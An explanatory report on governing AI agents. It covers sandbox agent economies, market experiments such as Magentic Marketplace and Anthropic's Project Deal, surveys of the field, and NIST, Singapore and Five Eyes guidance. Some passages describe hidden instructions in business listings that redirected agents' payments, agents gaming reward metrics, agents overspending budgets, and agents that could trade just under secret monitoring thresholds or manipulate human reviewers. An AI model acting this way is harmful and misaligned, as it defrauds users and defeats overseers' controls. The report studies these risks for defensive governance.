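A separate currency could reduce how much of a shock in the agents' market reaches the outside economy. Suppose agents trade in credits, and users can exchange no more than $10,000 worth of credits for dollars in total each day. If a fault made agents sell everything they owned, at most $10,000 would leave the market that day, even if nobody was watching. Agents could still do business with the outside world.

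### An auction with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues also want to use market design to make trade between agents fairer. Drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they suggest giving every user the same amount of virtual currency. Agents would bid on their users' behalf for shared resources, such as computing power or access to a dataset. A user who cared a lot about one resource could bid high for it but would have less left to spend on other resources.

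Dworkin's standard of fairness is the envy test. An allocation passes if no user would prefer another user's resources and unspent currency to their own.

A second-price auction shows how outside money can break this. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders have no reason to bid less than the good is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

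Suppose three users have 100 credits each and their agents bid 70, 50 and 40 for an hour on a powerful computer. The first user wins and pays 50. Now suppose the third user can bring in 60 credits from outside. With more to spend, that user's agent raises its bid to 100, wins, and pays 70.

| | First user ends with | Second user ends with | Third user ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | The hour and 50 credits | 100 credits | 100 credits |
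| Third user adds 60 credits | 100 credits | 100 credits | The hour and 90 credits |

The first result passes the envy test because neither the second nor the third user would gain by swapping 100 credits for the hour and 50 credits. The second user values the hour at 50 credits and would break even, while the third values it at 40 and would lose 10. The second result fails because the first user has only 100 credits and values the hour and 90 credits at 160.

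Nobody's need for the computer changed between the two auctions. The third user won because of wealth from outside the market, so equal budgets are fair only if the market's boundary keeps such wealth out. An operator could ban buying credits, but the third user might still pay the second in dollars for a favour inside the market, and the operator might never see the payment.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it wins. They also acknowledge that people without agents would need some other way to have their preferences counted.

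### Shared goals, credentials and oversight

A designed market could also reward agents for working towards a public goal. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "mission economy", after the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on directing markets at social problems. On a university campus, for instance, agents that controlled heating and lighting could earn credits for reducing waste in the energy grid.

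The operator has to measure progress, and agents may learn to improve the measurements without achieving the goal. An agent that earned credits for lower electricity readings might switch off equipment that people needed. Tomašev and colleagues also cite critics of mission-led policy in general, who say it oversimplifies problems, relies too much on government direction and favours particular industries.

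Credentials could also carry an agent's reputation. A marketplace might certify, for instance, that a seller's agent had completed its past deals.

If every user gets an equal budget, a person who registers ten times gets ten budgets. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that users prove they are unique human beings, through connections to people already verified or through an iris scan. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let an agent show it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its whole budget.

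One proposal divides oversight into three tiers. AI overseers would watch trades as they happened and enforce simple rules. They would pass suspicious cases to an automated adjudicator, which could freeze an account or a transaction while it gathered evidence. Human experts would decide only the most complex, novel or serious cases. The system is fast enough for the market, but false alarms could freeze many legitimate accounts.

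### What agents did in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents represented customers, and others restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search, ask businesses about prices and amenities, and pay for one offer.

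The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price. A purchase that lacked any requested item or amenity was worth nothing. They set the value of a satisfactory order at twice its average price, so a customer who paid $10 for a meal with an average price of $10 gained $10 if it was the right meal and lost $10 if it was the wrong one.

Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers when a search tool always returned the three best matches, but they did worse with an ordinary text search.

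Agents did even worse with longer lists of search results. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result suggests. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

Agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues reported that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in one setting GPT-4.1 chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third. This does not harm customers when the offers are equally good, but it gives businesses more reason to reply quickly than to improve what they sell. An operator could reduce the problem without better agents by holding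 all offers until a deadline and delivering them together.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated by claiming false awards, inventing reviews, spreading fear about competitors or hiding instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did not. Hidden instructions often led those three models to send every payment to the cheating business.

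The experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Neither side learned from earlier trades, so a dishonest restaurant could not lose its reputation. Simulated economies in general have had little testing against real ones. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed them and found that few systems combine validated economic mechanisms with a lasting connection to real data.

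### When one side has a better agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the estimated wholesale cost. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds.

To estimate the cost of a weak agent, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they studied. The baseline was the average price when DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, acted for both sides. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline, and sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less. The average deal was worth about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect house sales, and the figures for a phone could be quite different.

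Weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. The tests included some budgets too low for any sensible deal, to see whether the agent would walk away.

Anthropic ran a market with real goods in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their Claude agents then bargained without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later exchanged the goods, including a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

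Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for research. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a better agent was worth around 12% to 13% of the price.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. All the participants were volunteers from one company, which sells both models and benefits if customers believe the more expensive one is worth its price.

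Buyers lost much more by using a weak agent in Anthropic's market than in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Second-hand goods have no official price, which may give a skilled bargainer more room to negotiate. There is no room to negotiate in a shop that charges everyone the same price.

Market rules may not be enough to protect a user with a less capable agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in simulated bargaining over supply contracts, the share of deals that left one side with a loss varied with the models' capability. This pattern remained when the researchers changed the rules to remove the penalty for delay.

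### Whether richer users would pull ahead

Tomašev and colleagues fear a cycle in which wealthier people buy better agents, get better deals through them, and spend the profits on still better agents. They expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, so small differences could add up. A household whose agents spent $20,000 a year and overpaid by 2% would lose about $400 a year.

The experiments support one part of this argument, that a better model gets a better price, but they do not show that richer people will always have the better model. Cheap models improve quickly, and a household could rent a strong agent just to buy a car. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers, so small businesses may have more to lose than shoppers.

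Buyers' agents with larger budgets accepted offers sooner, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller than that of agents with the tightest budgets. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. A zero-knowledge proof would help only if the agent also did not reveal its budget. A simpler solution would be for the user to give the agent a limit for each purchase instead of access to a bank balance.

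*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and a credential that shows how capable an agent is, so that agents can choose to deal only with others of similar ability. Matching would protect a weak agent from a much stronger one, but it might also prevent a shopper with a weak agent from dealing with a large retailer.

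The same paper argues that agents could reduce another kind of inequality, the power of online platforms over their users. A mediocre agent that compares ten shops may still get its user a better deal than a platform that decides what the user sees. Whether people would end up worse off therefore depends partly on how badly platforms treat them now.

### Safety across many agents

Several of the same researchers later applied these ideas to more advanced AI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, could first emerge from a network of agents, none of which has that ability alone. In their small-scale example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes the report.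 Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group could do.

Their response is a sandbox economy with several layers of protection. Agents would have to meet safety standards before entering, and overseers would look for groups whose combined abilities were growing quickly. The market's rules would also make harmful behaviour expensive:

- Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would deposit a bond. It would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.
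- An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a higher fee, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.
- A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage agents from sending thousands of requests just because they cost almost nothing.

These charges assume that agents respond predictably to incentives. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that because agents are built with machine learning, people can't be sure what an agent is optimising, even when it is clearly optimising something. An agent with an unexpected goal might accept losing its bond to achieve that goal.

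The bond would still give the agent's owner, who loses the money, a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully. But it would favour owners who could afford large deposits, which works against the aim of equal bargaining power.

### The flash crash and circuit breakers

Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning about permeability. The trading programs involved were much simpler than today's agents. If agents traded at similar speeds in a market closely tied to the human economy, a failure among them could cause widespread financial harm.

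The crash also offers some evidence about circuit breakers. During the crash, a futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in its main share-index contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover soon after trading resumed. This suggests that even a very short halt can interrupt a chain of automated reactions, though it doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The pause covered only that contract. Many individual shares continued to trade elsewhere at absurd prices, some for as little as a cent, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades.

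A circuit breaker for agents would have the same weakness if the agents could move to another market while the first was closed. The breaker would have to cover every linked market or close the links between them.

In their later paper, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that respond in stages. If agents suddenly started trading much more often, or one group bought up most of a resource, the system could first raise charges or limit the number of requests from those agents. In a serious case, it could stop all non-essential activity until someone identified the cause. A staged response does less damage when the alarm is false, for example when trading jumps because of a popular sale.

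They would also keep the details of the monitoring system secret from agents. An agent that knew the threshold could trade just below it or rush to sell before a halt. But secrecy makes it harder for users to tell whether the operator has applied the rules fairly, so an outside auditor would need to see the rules.

### Who runs the market, and what it can keep out

The operator of a sandbox economy could set budgets, choose the shared goals, freeze accounts and decide who might exchange credits for money. If many agents depended on one market, that market would be a chokepoint, like a card network or a large shop. Google, which owns DeepMind, also develops agents and the protocols they use to communicate and pay, so it would have a commercial interest in the rules.

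Tomašev and colleagues call for open standards, so that agents can move between platforms, and for new liability laws. They suggest that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a company. That would help a victim who could not tell which agent caused the harm. But a group of agents may own nothing, so the law would also have to specify who pays compensation.

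A more basic difficulty is that a separate market's value comes from its effects outside, and every channel that lets those effects out can also let out harm. In the later paper, Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They propose that people check agents' outputs before these affect real systems, but they accept that the volume could overwhelm the reviewers or that a capable system could manipulate them. The evidence on approval prompts suggests that reviewers would start to miss things well before the volume overwhelmed them.

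Separation looks most practical where one organisation already controls what the agents are trading, as in the pilots that Tomašev and colleagues recommend, which include a campus energy grid and the water supply of a farming district. A university can decide who receives credits and can switch the system off without closing anyone's bank account. Separation is much harder in consumer shopping, because agents already buy from ordinary shops with ordinary money, and a shopper would have little reason to move to a market with fewer sellers and a currency that is hard to spend elsewhere.

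## What surveys of the field find missing

Separate markets for agents exist mostly as proposals and simulations, and many other ideas for governing agents have had little more testing. *AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 field guide by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls the proposed measures "largely untested". According to the guide, few researchers were working on them, mainly in civil society, public research institutes and the leading AI companies.

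Three other overviews cover much of the same ground. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a 44-author report led from the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines harm that arises between agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, by Mubarak Raji and Masooda Bashir, is a systematic review of academic papers. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets research priorities for AI safety as a whole and has a companion report on agents.

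### How the overviews divide the subject

| Overview | Categories | What it reports as missing |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS guide, 2025 | Five aims: alignment, control, visibility, security and robustness, societal integration | Tests of most measures; researchers and funding; ways to assess economic and political effects |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Failures between agents, including collusion, conflict and failures that spread | Protection for groups of agents, which making each agent safe does not provide |
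| Raji and Bashir, 2026 | Two views of agents (as systems pursuing goals, and as agents of a principal), plus privacy and the roles of different parties | An agreed definition; studies of what developers do; legal traditions other than common law; voices from outside the Global North |
| Singapore companion report, 2026 | Ten principles in three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring | Settled practice for systems of several agents and for the supply chains behind agents |

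The same measure can appear under different headings. IAPS counts agent IDs as a form of visibility, while the Singapore report treats traceable identity as a design-stage decision. IAPS lists rollbacks under control, while the Singapore report lists them with emergency stops under "interruptibility".

The IAPS categories help a policymaker check whether anyone is working on each aim. The Singapore principles are easier for a company to act on, because each one addresses a specific hazard and assigns tasks to specific parties. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, the developer ties an agent's permissions to its current task, the deployer decides which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud company provides an isolated place to run the agent.

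Hammond and colleagues focus on problems that neither list handles well if applied to one agent at a time. IAPS describes one of their experiments, in which two simulated self-driving cars were both meant to drive safely, but one followed an American convention for giving way and the other an Indian one. They crashed in 77.5% of simulations. Each car might have passed a test among cars that shared its convention.

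### How 3,000 papers became 21

Only the systematic review reports how many works it considered. Raji and Bashir searched Google Scholar and four other repositories for work from 2020 to 2025, using phrases such as "agentic AI governance". They found more than 3,000 papers, of which about 995 were specifically about AI governance. They then removed 552 about physical machines, such as drones and self-driving cars, and 389 about other kinds of AI, such as chatbots. They excluded 33 of the remaining 54 because they had not been peer-reviewed.

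Sixteen of the final 21 papers date from 2025. Raji and Bashir classify 15 as at least partly conceptual or theoretical and only one as empirical, a study of practitioners' views on agents in business processes. The academic literature therefore contains very little evidence about what works.

The peer-review rule has a large effect because companies and think tanks often publish first in this field. OpenAI's white paper, the source of many later proposals, is not among the 21. Neither is *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, although a peer-reviewed journal published it in 2025. The search or the later exclusions therefore probably left out some relevant work. The list does include three articles from American law reviews, which students usually edit.

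The review counts the features that the papers attribute to agents, finding goal complexity in 16 papers and work with other agents in nine. It doesn't count which measures the papers propose or which actors they assign them to. Raji and Bashir discuss the responsibilities of international bodies, regulators, developers, deployers, researchers and users. Following the legal scholar Anat Lior, they place most of the responsibility on developers until specific rules assign it differently.

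The other overviews can't fill this gap. IAPS draws on a literature review and expert interviews, and lists 20 example measures, four for each aim. The even split reflects how IAPS chose its examples, so it doesn't show which measures have the most support. The Singapore report compares developers' documents and research with laws and standards, and treats a practice that recurs across them as a sign of agreement. It describes its findings as exploratory.

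### What 30 products disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers products rather than proposals. This latest edition records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Seven of the researchers filled in the entries, and at least one other person checked each one.

The catalogue listed no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%), compared with about 8% of its other entries. The share of empty safety entries was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

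| What the developer documents publicly | Agents out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | 67% |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 | 30% |
| Stable identifying text and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 | 23% |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 | 17% |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 | 10% |
| Cryptographically signed requests to websites | 1 | 3% |

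Six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI.

Developers seldom test the complete agent, as opposed to the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues count four products with a safety report specific to the agent, though they give the number as two in a case study in the same paper. A report on the model alone can give buyers false confidence in the agent. Businesses can configure their own agents with HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, but neither they nor HubSpot are well placed to test the result, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the businesses can't inspect the model.

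*The AI Agent Index* reported the same imbalance in February 2025, finding ample information about what agents could do and little about safety. The second edition covers fewer systems and selects them by different criteria, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved.

### The limits of public documents

An empty entry means Staufer and colleagues found no disclosure, but the company may still have tested its agent. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The gap between disclosure and practice may be wider for Chinese companies. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, but the researchers acknowledge that companies may follow practices they do not document publicly.

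A filled entry is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not test the agents. They recorded that 20 agents have a documented way to stop, but did not check how well it works during a task. HubSpot says an outside firm tried to break into Breeze but gives neither the method nor the results.

Identification is easier for outsiders to check, because any website can compare an agent's requests with what its developer has published. Perplexity publishes identifying text for its software, but Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic signatures to get around blocks, which Perplexity's own documents did not disclose.

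The Index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, so even a perfect catalogue of public products would have missed the agents behind the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. Finding the risks of internal agents requires access to a company's records or staff.

### Identification is ahead in standards, but not in use

The overviews broadly agree that tools for identifying agents are more mature than tools for detecting and repairing the harm they cause. Otsuka and colleagues, who reviewed about 80 sources on agent identity, state this most clearly. They consider authentication the most mature function. They find that delegation works in simple cases but not along chains of agents, and that governance remains "largely diagnostic", meaning that documents describe problems without giving usable controls.

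Even authentication is still underdeveloped. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and rated only one as ready for production. It provides a way to verify which program is running, but not what that program is allowed to do.

The Singapore companion report finds the strongest agreement at the design stage, which covers permissions, identity and record-keeping. Practice for groups of agents is less settled. Growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough, so in 2026 the main report also made "societal resilience", which includes responding to incidents, a separate research area.

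IAPS doesn't rank the measures this way. It says rollbacks could "theoretically" work as they do in banking, but it also lists agent IDs among the measures that need more testing. The Index complicates the ranking further, because far more products have a documented stop control than give websites a reliable way to recognise them. A company can add a stop button without anyone else's cooperation, and its customers will want one. An identifier is useful only if websites check it, and it may lead them to block the agent.

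These four overviews also share authors and cite each other, so their agreement provides less confirmation than agreement between four separate investigations would, though their conclusions may well be right. Stephen Casper was a senior author of the Index and a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. Alan Chan contributed to the Consensus and to the multi-agent report, and wrote two of the 21 papers in the systematic review. Noam Kolt, the Index's other senior author, wrote another of those papers. Alex Leung, who wrote the identity survey with two others, also contributed to the Consensus.

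### More research or more pressure

The overviews differ most on what should happen next. IAPS wants more people and money to develop and test the measures. Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that closing the gaps in agent identity will take basic research as well as engineering. The Singapore Consensus also sets out a long research agenda, but it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed.

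The right diagnosis depends on the problem. OpenAI evidently could add monitoring to its training runs once it had a reason to after the Medicare incident, so a lack of research was probably not the obstacle. But a company cannot adopt a standard for tracing permission through a chain of sub-agents, even under pressure, if no such standard is ready.

The overviews also differ on what agent governance covers. None of the ten Singapore principles concerns who can afford a good agent or who gains political power from controlling many of them. IAPS includes both issues and suggests schemes to give everyone access to agents. Raji and Bashir are more concerned with who helps make the rules, and they want countries outside the Global North involved early because the first round of AI governance largely left them out.

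IAPS also warns about "hyperswitching", in which assistants move millions of customers from one company to another over a small difference in price or quality. The effects could resemble a bank run. The Singapore principle on multi-agent stability covers some harms of this kind, but the report assigns its tasks mainly to developers, deployers and cloud companies. As with price collusion, they may all see too little of the market to notice.

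## Which proposals governments and standards bodies took up

A government can see more of a market than any one developer can, and it can make companies cooperate. But so far, official texts on agents have mostly covered how a single organisation should run its own agents.

### What counts as uptake

Officials can take up a proposal in three ways, and more than one can apply to the same proposal. They can cite it, which shows that they knew of the work but not that they agreed with it. They can match it by recommending the same measure without citing the proposal. Or they can make the measure binding.

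A match between a proposal and an official measure is weak evidence of influence, because many measures for agents come from older computer security practice. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. By 1983 the US Department of Defense wanted secure computer systems to keep audit records. A security official would probably recommend both measures without having read any papers on AI agents.

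In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that many of the security problems with agents' identities are the same ones identity systems have had for decades. They warn against shared passwords, long-lived access keys and overly broad permissions, all of which caused trouble before AI agents were in use.

### Identifiers and delegation

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, asked for comments on a possible project about agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list five areas of interest:

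- telling agents apart from people
- controlling what each agent can access
- linking an agent to its user
- recording actions under the agent's own identity
- tracking where the agent's prompts and data came from

Tracking where data comes from could help defend against prompt injection, since a payment tool could refuse an instruction that came from an email rather than from the user.

Much of this matches the research on agents. Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's identity to a person's, how an agent can prove it has authority to take a particular action, and how to keep tamper-proof logs. They describe agents as acting "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals", which is close to OpenAI's 2023 wording.

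But the concept paper cites none of the research. It names NIST's own guidelines and existing technical standards, including OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, on which South and colleagues also built their method of delegation. Two groups extending the same login standards to agents are likely to reach similar designs, so the match could have arisen without any influence.

The concept paper is also narrower than the research. Chan and colleagues wanted a bank or website to be able to recognise a stranger's agent. Booth and colleagues would start with agents inside an organisation, such as those that help staff, analyse security data or write software. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though they say later work could cover public-facing agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from outside, so the project's first version would not have helped the company identify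 them.

In August NIST acknowledged that agents used by consumers are harder to manage. A business has little control over a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password with it, the business may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

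NIST's project has moved slowly. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In October NIST published a second post in its series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). By November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "soliciting comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page now uses in place of AI.) The NCCoE had not yet decided whether to build a demonstration.

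NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI systems. Two of the five planned versions cover single agents and groups of agents, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS. This project may have practical effects sooner because US federal agencies already have to apply controls from the catalogue, so the new versions could influence what they require of their own AI agents.

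Singapore has given companies more specific advice in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026. The framework recommends that every agent have a unique identity, which an organisation may need to tie to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also recommends that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

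IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It now asks for identities that others can verify cryptographically and for a central catalogue of an organisation's agents. It also says that an agent's authority should have a time limit and generally not be transferable.

This last recommendation conflicts with the method South and colleagues proposed, which lets an agent pass some of its authority to a sub-agent. If authority were not transferable, Maria might herself have to authorise the sub-agent that fetched her electricity bill. That would protect her if an attacker had hijacked the first agent, but she would have more prompts to approve. NIST instead points to emerging specifications, such as Transaction Tokens, that aim to narrow an agent's authority each time one agent passes it to another. Officials agree that agents need identities, but they have not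 agreed on how authority should pass between agents.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth and many other internet standards, is working on some of the same problems. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. It came up in the working groups on OAuth and on identifying software across several systems, and in an exploratory session on delegation and tracing.

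Participants at the meeting discussed a weakness that Chan and colleagues had tried to fix with instance IDs in 2024. OAuth gives each client program an identifier, but engineers have not always been clear about whether it identifies the software or one running copy of it. Flanagan treats this as an old ambiguity in OAuth, so this is another case where similarity to a proposal does not show that the proposal had influence. The discussion was also a long way from a finished standard.

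Flanagan worries that services will collect more information than they need. A user might ask an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs very little of this information, and may not even need the user's name to check that the agent has permission to book. Chan and colleagues had also warned that long-lasting IDs could let companies track people, but none of the questions in NIST's concept paper covers how to keep an agent's user anonymous.

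China's national standard is meant for agents that communicate with each other, so its identity system appears to address more of the problem between organisations than NIST's first project would. However, the standard's announcement does not show how many companies use it.

### Human approval, limits and shutdown

All seven practices in OpenAI's white paper have some counterpart in the January version of Singapore's framework.

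| Practice in OpenAI's white paper (2023) | Closest advice from IMDA (January 2026) |
|---|---|
| Test whether the agent suits the task | Test the whole workflow, repeatedly and in realistic conditions |
| Limit the agent and require approval for the weightiest actions | Give it the minimum tools and data; have a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Give it cautious default behaviour | Prompt it to summarise its understanding and ask for clarification before it proceeds |
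| Make its actions and reasoning legible | Log its plan and reasoning for the user to check |
| Have a second AI system monitor it | Use agents to monitor other agents |
| Make its actions attributable | Give it a unique identity and record whom it acts for |
| Make sure people can shut it down | Prepare ways to take it offline; consider termination and fallback solutions for catastrophic failures |

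IMDA's guidance on default behaviour only partly matches OpenAI's. It covers asking questions but not OpenAI's other suggestions, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money.

IMDA does not cite the white paper or the papers by Chan and colleagues. Most of the works it cites come from technology companies, consultancies and security organisations, but it also cites some research on agents. Its levels of human involvement, which range from a person approving every step to a person only observing, come from a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. For examples of when to involve a person, it cites the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

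IMDA cites a white paper on the difficulties of agent identity from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. The OpenID Foundation (2026) dates that paper to 7 October 2025, so an official text cited it less than four months after it was published. OpenAI's white paper had been available for two years. IMDA may have preferred more recent work, or work closer to a technical standard. Ideas from the older papers could also have reached IMDA indirectly, through the works it does cite.

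OpenAI's white paper and IMDA's guidance are similar except where a practice depends on another company. The white paper considers whether a compute provider should shut down a customer's agent. IMDA's guidance lists model developers, tool providers and users among those involved with an agent, but not compute providers. It advises an organisation to set its suppliers' obligations by contract, which does not help outsiders whom the agent harms.

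In May, IMDA made its advice on limits more specific. It recommends using software to block a forbidden tool rather than relying on a prompt that tells the agent not to use it. Google's policy engine works on the same principle, as do the access controls companies have long applied to their staff.

Officials have also recognised the problem of people approving actions without reading them. NIST compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one. It warns that if agents ask too many questions, users will learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. IMDA would require approval only for significant steps, which fits the evidence from Anthropic's experiment better than requiring it for everything.

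OpenAI's white paper asked how to measure whether human oversight was meaningful. The May version from IMDA suggests recording how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate or quick decisions could be a sign of careless approval, but they could also mean that most requests were harmless. A company would learn more by inserting a fake dangerous request among the real ones, as Anthropic did.

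IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, decides when the agent that handles its staff's IT requests needs approval. Dayos scored each type of request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are low-risk. The agent handles these without an engineer, but the user confirms the result and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The example makes the advice easier to apply, but it omits error rates, which would show how well the system works.

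Six cybersecurity agencies published similar advice in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* at the start of May. They were the US agencies CISA and the National Security Agency, and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the 30-page document the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agentic AI.

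CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend building in security controls from the start and beginning with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage telling organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until standards mature, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

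A company can follow the advice on reversibility by letting an agent schedule meetings, which are easy to reschedule, but not send emails to outsiders. IMDA also considers reversibility when judging how risky an agent is. Neither approach provides the rollbacks that Chan and colleagues proposed, so neither would make an airline cancel a ticket that an agent bought by mistake.

### Advice and law

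Most of these texts are not legally binding. Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. After an accident, a court might still consider the advice when deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care. OpenAI's white paper described a similar role for its baseline practices.

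Incident reporting has come closest to becoming a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It also sets reporting deadlines for companies that supply AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants. Australia is still considering a reporting duty.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act will also require human oversight, automatic logs and a way to stop the system. Any system that screens applicants would have to comply, whether or not it is an agent. An agent that only shops for its user would probably not be covered.

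The table gives the highest level of support for each proposal in the official texts and laws described here.

| Proposal | Uptake | Form it took |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Binding for some developers | EU reporting duties; Australia is considering one |
| Human approval of serious actions | Cited and matched; binding later for high-risk systems in the EU | IMDA recommends approval at significant steps; the AI Act will require human oversight |
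| Activity logs | Matched; binding later for high-risk systems in the EU | IMDA recommends logs; Booth and colleagues ask how to make them tamper-proof |
| Shutdown | Matched; binding later for high-risk systems in the EU | Organisations stop their own agents; no role for compute providers |
| Limits on tools and data | Matched | Least privilege, from older security practice |
| Monitoring by a second AI system | Matched | IMDA recommends it within an organisation |
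| Agent IDs and identity binding | Cited and matched | Mostly for an organisation's own agents; China's standard covers connected agents |
| Delegation to sub-agents | Cited, partly matched | Officials recognise the problem but favour different solutions |
| Communication protocols | Matched | China's standard; IMDA recommends standard protocols where they apply |
| Monitoring across many companies' agents | Little | IMDA lists collusion between pricing agents as a risk |
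| Rollbacks | Little | Advice to prefer reversible actions |
| Agent channels | None | |
| Commitment devices | None | |
| Sandbox economies | None | |

For the first two "cited" entries, IMDA cited related research, not the papers by Chan or South and colleagues.

### Why some proposals got further

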